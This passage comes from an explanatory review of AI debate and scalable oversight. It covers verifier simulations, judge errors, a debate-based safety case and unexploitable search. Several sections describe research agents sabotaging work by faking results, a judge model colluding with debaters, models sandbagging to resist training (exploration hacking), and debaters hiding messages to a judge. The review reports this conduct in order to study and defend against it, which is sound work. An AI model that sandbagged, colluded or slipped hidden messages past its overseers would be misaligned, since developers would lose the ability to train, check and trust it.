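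The theorem assumes a valid decomposition, so debates like this one can't show whether its guarantee holds in practice. Guan and Hou also kept the debates shallow and didn't include arguments with deliberately hidden flaws, so their experiment doesn't show whether the protocol can handle obfuscated arguments. Arcadia Alignment plans to study protocols that reward debaters for splitting problems into simpler claims.

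*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) criticises research on debate more broadly for neglecting how a model learns the correct answers, and argues that learning should be central to the subject.

### Models that learn to give checkable answers

For some problems, an ordinary program can be the judge. Suppose a model claims that the largest number dividing both 84 and 30 is 6, and adds that 6 = 3 × 30 − 84. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 must also divide 3 × 30 − 84, which is 6, so it can't be larger than 6. A program can check the equation and confirm that 6 divides both numbers, so nobody has to trust the model.

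Amit and colleagues (2025) extend this idea to interactive proofs with what they call self-proving models. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) describes the method as training a model that must convince a fixed checking program each time it answers. The program protects against false answers from every prover, however badly trained. Training affects only how often the model can prove its right answers, which the researchers measure as an average over many questions. In debate, however, a badly trained Bob can let false answers through.

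In prover-verifier games, a model learns to write solutions that a weaker checker can follow. Kirchner and colleagues (2024) found that this training also made solutions easier for people to check in limited time. Elasky and colleagues distinguish rewarding clear reasoning, as these games do, from rewarding true conclusions. Other researchers have studied when the equilibria of such games amount to valid proof systems.

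Large-scale training in mathematics already uses something like debate. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 system by Shao and others in which one model criticises a proof and another criticises the criticism. A second critic could help with the invented errors that Kenton and colleagues saw, because it gives the judge a reason to doubt a false objection. Such systems check proofs that a model has written out, so they don't test arguments too long to write.

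### One person questioning one model

Zhang and colleagues ask when a person can safely accept a claim after questioning a single model. The claim stays fixed throughout. In each round the person chooses something to check, the model supplies the details, and the person carries out the check. The person rejects the claim if any check fails or the rounds run out, and accepts it once enough checks have passed.

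In the oracle model of debate, a person's answer counts as the truth, but here the person can make mistakes. Suppose that a false claim passes a correctly performed check with probability at most q, and that the person performs each check correctly with probability at least c, whatever has happened in earlier rounds. If acceptance requires n passes, the chance of accepting a false claim is at most

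(1 − c(1 − q))^n

For example, someone can check a claimed matrix product AB = C by picking a random list r of zeros and ones and comparing A(Br) with Cr. A wrong product fails this test at least half the time, so q = 1/2. Zhang and colleagues assume that a person does each test correctly about 99% of the time, but would do the full multiplication correctly only about 94% of the time with the same total effort. Five tests then accept a wrong product at most 3.3% of the time, compared with up to 6.2% for the full multiplication. The five tests accept a right product at least 91% of the time. The reliability figures are illustrative and don't come from measurements of people.

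Fragile claims are much harder to check this way. Suppose a conference timetable must meet 100 requirements, and in each round a person checks one at random and is right 90% of the time. If only one requirement fails, it takes more than 300 passed checks to reduce the risk of accepting the timetable to 5%. With that many checks, the theorem's lower bound on the chance of accepting a correct timetable is close to zero. The claim has a sensitivity of 100, so sensitivity-limited debate with a limit of 4 would also reject it.

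Zhang and colleagues also ran simulations with a second model in place of the person. They used 198 science questions from GPQA Diamond and 513 multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test. The table shows how often the verifier accepted the prover's first answer unchanged.

| Test | Prover / verifier | Right first answers accepted | Wrong first answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
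| GPQA Diamond | Sonnet 4.6 / Haiku 4.5 | 66.9% | 14.9% |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4 / GPT-5.4-mini | 54.2% | 4.4% |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 57.4% | 3 of 8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Sonnet 4.6 / Haiku 4.5 | 25.0% | 32.1% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5 / Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.5% | 36.9% |

On the harder test, Haiku accepted wrong answers slightly more often than right ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it may have lacked the knowledge to check difficult claims, and so questioned only the parts it partly understood. In another test on GPQA Diamond, they gave Sonnet the right answer and told it to defend a wrong one. Haiku accepted 6.1% of these wrong answers, and 9.1% when they also told Sonnet that the verifier was a smaller model.

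The verifier models chose their own questions and could accept an answer at any point, so the simulations don't test the theorem's bounds. Zhang and colleagues propose a human study comparing checking a claim all at once with checking it in small steps, using the same claims and total time.

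## Errors by the judge and other conditions for safety

The theorems about debate assume that the judge answers the last question correctly. Real judges make mistakes, and the harm depends less on how many they make than on whether a debater can predict them.

### Random and systematic mistakes

Suppose the judge in a ledger debate misreads one entry in 1,000, at random. Bob can still follow a false total down to a false entry, and the judge reads that entry correctly 99.9% of the time. If the verdict is decided by a majority of three debates, a lie succeeds at most about three times in a million.

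Suppose the judge reads every entry correctly except one, a handwritten 1 that the judge always reads as a 7. If Alice knows this, she can add 6 to the true total and put the whole excess into that entry. Bob traces the error to that entry, the judge reads a 7, and Alice wins. Bob has no other false claim to attack, so she wins every time, and adding judges who misread the same digit doesn't help. An honest Alice can also lose, because if she gives the true total, a dishonest Bob can lead the judge to the same entry.

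The theorem still holds in this example. It guarantees the total the judge would get by reading the whole ledger, and that total is 6 too high.

Human biases often resemble the misread digit. AISI notes that these biases are highly correlated over time and between judges. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* that evaluators' biases can cause systematic errors in oversight.

### Letting Bob overrule the judge

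*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) proposes giving Bob a limited power to overrule the judge. The proposal assumes that people answer at most a fraction ε of questions wrongly, though nobody knows which ones. Bob chooses a rule that marks at most a fraction ε of questions. If the debate reaches a marked question, he can replace the judge's answer with any answer he likes.

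When a false claim depends on the judge's mistakes, Bob can mark the questions the judge gets wrong and correct the answers. Alice has to be able to win with a true claim even if Bob falsifies the answers he has marked. With unlimited debaters, she can therefore win exactly when her argument still holds with a fraction ε of the answers wrong.

In the vote among 99 papers, an ε of 10% lets Bob mark nine papers and rewrite their answers. If 66 papers support the claim, 57 still do afterwards, so Alice keeps her majority. If only 58 support it, he can reduce them to 49, and she loses even though her claim is true. In the ledger, changing a single entry changes the total, so she can't defend any total.

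The fraction ε has to be measured over some set of questions, and Irving points out that the choice of set matters. It could be the questions people normally answer or the ones trained debaters bring to the judge. Suppose people are wrong about one ordinary question in 1,000, and all their mistakes concern one obscure statistical technique. If debaters steer every debate towards that technique, the judge may be wrong nearly every time. Developers can watch the debaters to learn which questions they bring up, but they still have to assume that people answer those questions well.

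A reader raised a related objection in which the judge is not a human but an oracle that knows whether any given program ever stops. If the debate is about one program, Bob can mark all the questions relevant to it, because they are a tiny fraction of the questions about all programs. Alice can then win only if she can settle the matter without the oracle.

Another reader asked how anyone could choose ε when there are no correct answers to compare with. One reply suggested checking ordinary answers against those of larger expert teams with more time. Another suggested raising ε until the system stops making useful progress, then lowering it slightly. This bases the margin on how large it can be while the system remains useful, rather than on how often people are wrong.

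Bob's list of marked questions would also be too long to write down. Irving suggested using a snapshot of Bob, called Cliff, who says whether he would mark a given question and is then reset. The judge can check that Cliff doesn't mark too many by testing him on a random sample of questions. But Cliff would have to work out in advance which judgements to distrust anywhere in the debate, and Irving did not know how to avoid this. He was also unsure how well the method would work for debaters with limited computation.

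### A safety case built on debate

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by faking results. The company trains the agent with prover-estimator debate and keeps training it while it is in use. The argument has four main claims, and theorems about the protocol can support parts of only two.

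| Claim | What a protocol theorem can show | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium | Debaters with realistic computing power could play such an equilibrium | Whether training finds it |
| At that equilibrium, errors are rare | Debate gives nearly the same answers as people judging the whole tree of arguments | Whether those answers are true |
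| Errors stay rare in use | Nothing | Whether continued training keeps up with new situations |
| Rare errors are tolerable | Nothing | How much harm a few bad actions can do |

Buhl and colleagues wrote the sketch before the prover-estimator paper came out and left room for the proofs. The theorem that limits Alice's error rate at equilibrium now supports part of the second claim, if her arguments are stable and she can answer almost every subclaim. Buhl and colleagues had no evidence that real arguments are stable, and left that part of their diagram blank.

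Even people who judged every branch of the tree could reach false conclusions. For example, Alice might change the meaning of a word between subclaims. Cross-examination can expose this, but prover-estimator debate has no such step. In practice, a model would do most of the judging in place of people, and it might misrepresent their views or collude with the debaters. Buhl and colleagues suggest choosing a model weak enough for tests to show that it can't deceive people this way. They expect good human judgement to be one of the hardest parts of the case to establish.

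### Strategies the models never try

Reinforcement learning can reward only what a model does. Suppose Bob knows a strong objection to a certain kind of false claim but never uses it. Training can't reinforce the objection, Alice's false claims keep winning, and both models' scores level off as if they had reached equilibrium. This is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids a behaviour so that training won't reinforce it.

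Buhl and colleagues think this is the main way training could stop short of equilibrium, though they call that view mostly a hunch. Their safety case needs an exploration guarantee, meaning evidence that the models aren't passing up large rewards. One idea is to freeze Alice and keep training Bob. If her reward hardly falls, he probably wasn't holding back a much better strategy. This test doesn't require a definition of scheming, but it works only if the extra training makes Bob try strategies he had avoided. Buhl and colleagues did not know how to get a robust guarantee.

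Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) showed in *Exploration Hacking* that models can do this. They trained language models to underperform in specific ways, and these models then resisted reinforcement learning on biosecurity and AI research tasks while still doing well on related ones. Current frontier models sometimes reasoned explicitly about holding back when they had enough information about their training, and did so more often when they picked up that information indirectly from their surroundings.

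The problem is smaller in sensitivity-limited debate, where a short program can play Bob. Alice could still withhold her best arguments, but she would then lose debates she could have won, and her false claims would be no better protected from refutation.

### Learning what the judge accepts

Even willing models have to learn how to win. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Tosca Lechner and colleagues study debaters who know only a set of rules the judge might be using. In each round, one debater, Alice, answers a new question, and the two debaters exchange arguments. They then hear the verdict but never see the correct answer.

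The first theorem covers debaters who cooperate to learn the truth and make no random choices. The best possible limit on their wrong answers equals a number called the debate learning dimension. This is the largest number of mistakes an adversary can force by choosing the questions and verdicts, as long as the verdicts fit at least one of the possible rules.

For opposing debaters, the result depends on how one scores Bob. If he only minimises the number of debates he loses in the worst case, all his strategies are equally good, because an Alice who is always right beats him every time. Lechner and colleagues give an example with one repeated question, two possible answers and two possible arguments. One argument makes the judge give the right answer whatever Bob says. With the other, the judge follows Bob. A quarter of the time, Alice starts with the wrong answer and the useless argument.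 If Bob agrees with her, the judge does too, and she never changes her answer. On average, these debaters are wrong in at least a quarter of all rounds.

The remedy is to count only the debates Bob lost but could have won, a measure called regret. He then objects whenever an objection can succeed, and Alice makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average, however many rounds they play.

Minimising regret doesn't always solve the problem. In another example, cooperating debaters make at most one mistake, while opponents who each minimise their worst-case regret can be wrong in half the rounds. But in that example Alice keeps guessing at random on a question even after the first verdict has revealed the answer. She could learn from that verdict without increasing her worst-case regret, so the example shows that the scoring rule permits poor learning, not that competition requires it. Cooperation also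 assumes that both models want the judge to reach the truth, an assumption debate was meant to avoid.

A few wrong verdicts by the judge can cause many more mistakes by the debaters. If the debate learning dimension is d and the judge gives k wrong verdicts, some sets of rules force every learner to make a number of mistakes proportional to kd. In the proof of this lower bound, only one argument out of 4d can reveal that the answer is yes, so an adversary needs to corrupt only the verdicts on that argument. With d = 10 and k = 20, the debaters make about 200 mistakes in 800 rounds, an error rate of 25%, although the judge is wrong in only 2.5% of rounds. A randomised strategy for cooperating debaters keeps the average number of mistakes to at most 16kd.

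### Settings that can tolerate a few errors

A guarantee that errors are rare is useful only if a few errors can't cause a disaster. A setting is low-stakes if the decisions a system makes before its developers can retrain it can do only limited harm. The agent in the safety case works in an offline data centre for, say, 12 hours, doing work that would take people one or two weeks. It then sends back a research paper, and the developers reset the data centre. A separately trained checker debates the paper several times, and the developers use the paper only if it passes every time.

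Buhl and colleagues assume the worst about each remaining error, and argue that sabotage would take more bad actions than the agent can get away with in one run. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions per run, 0.1% of them are bad, and sabotage needs ten bad actions. If the errors are independent, ten or more occur in about one run in nine million. But a limit on the average error rate doesn't make errors independent. An agent that behaved perfectly in nine runs out of ten could take ten bad actions in the tenth and have the same average. The argument therefore needs a further reason why errors can't cluster, and the equilibrium theorem doesn't supply one.

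If a single action can be catastrophic, retraining comes too late, so the third and fourth claims both fail. Buhl and colleagues accept that the most dangerous systems probably won't be low-stakes. They hope that earlier systems, under careful restrictions, could help with the research needed to make later ones safe. They describe their argument as "not that strong with current techniques".

Three of the four authors later described a danger in that plan. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that AI agents doing safety research could produce convincing but catastrophically misleading assessments even if they aren't trying to sabotage anything. Much of this research has no clear criteria for success, and human judgement about it is systematically flawed. In a forum version of the paper, they add that debate may not solve this, because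 debate has no good way to combine correlated evidence.

### What a correct debate can still reveal

Alice can also win honestly while sending the judge an unrequested message, as Holland and colleagues showed for the random-judgement protocol. In a debate about bridge safety, for example, she could prove that the bridge is unsafe while choosing evidence that also hints at neglected maintenance.

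Their theorems measure how much she reveals by shifting each stated probability by Δ. If Δ is below 1/(16d), where d is the protocol's accuracy setting, her chance of winning stays within 1.4 percentage points of the honest result. Over T steps, the information she reveals is at least proportional to

h × min(1, Δ²T)

where h measures the judge's initial uncertainty about the hidden matter. The theorem assumes that every step has between a 1% and a 99% chance of coming out as yes.

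For the least sensitive programs in the published protocol, d is 150, so each shift must be smaller than 0.04 percentage points. Δ²T then reaches 1 only after about 5.8 million steps. This is a slow way to send a message, though the theorem doesn't rule out faster ones.

If Bob can also challenge the average error over the last W steps, an Alice who shifts her estimates by at least 1/(d√W) wins at most once in 150 debates, while an honest Alice with a true claim still wins at least 60% of the time. W must exceed 256 for this challenge to catch any shifts that the original protocol tolerates. With W = 256 and d = 150, a challenge could require about 11 billion human answers if every step depended on human judgement.

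A misaligned model may be able to serve a hidden aim without shifting any numbers. In *Unexploitable search*, Pfau and Irving (2025) consider tasks with many correct solutions, such as writing code or giving research advice, where the model could pick solutions that also serve its aim or carry a hidden message. Alice has the same freedom when she chooses how to split a claim. If she has 16 equally good ways to split each claim, each choice can carry four bits, and a debate with five levels can carry 20 bits.

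Pfau and Irving propose a game to make such choices unpredictable. Bob secretly picks a test for bad outputs, and Alice produces an output. She wins if it passes the test. If it fails, Bob wins only if he can produce a similarly good output that passes. With unlimited computation, Alice's equilibrium strategy is to choose at random, with equal probability, among all the best-scoring outputs. If every bad output has a good one near it with a similar score, at least half of her outputs will be good.

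One reader objected that this could make a well-behaved Alice worse, because Bob could choose a test that flags good outputs and so push her towards producing bad ones half the time. The reader preferred to penalise a model for departing from what a careful person would have written. A reply argued that the game could still stop Alice from pursuing the same hidden aim across many tasks, even if some outputs were bad. Pfau and Irving did not know whether the game would work for players with limited computation. Another reply suggested testing the game on a model trained to write insecure code, to see whether playing it brought the rate of security flaws back to normal.
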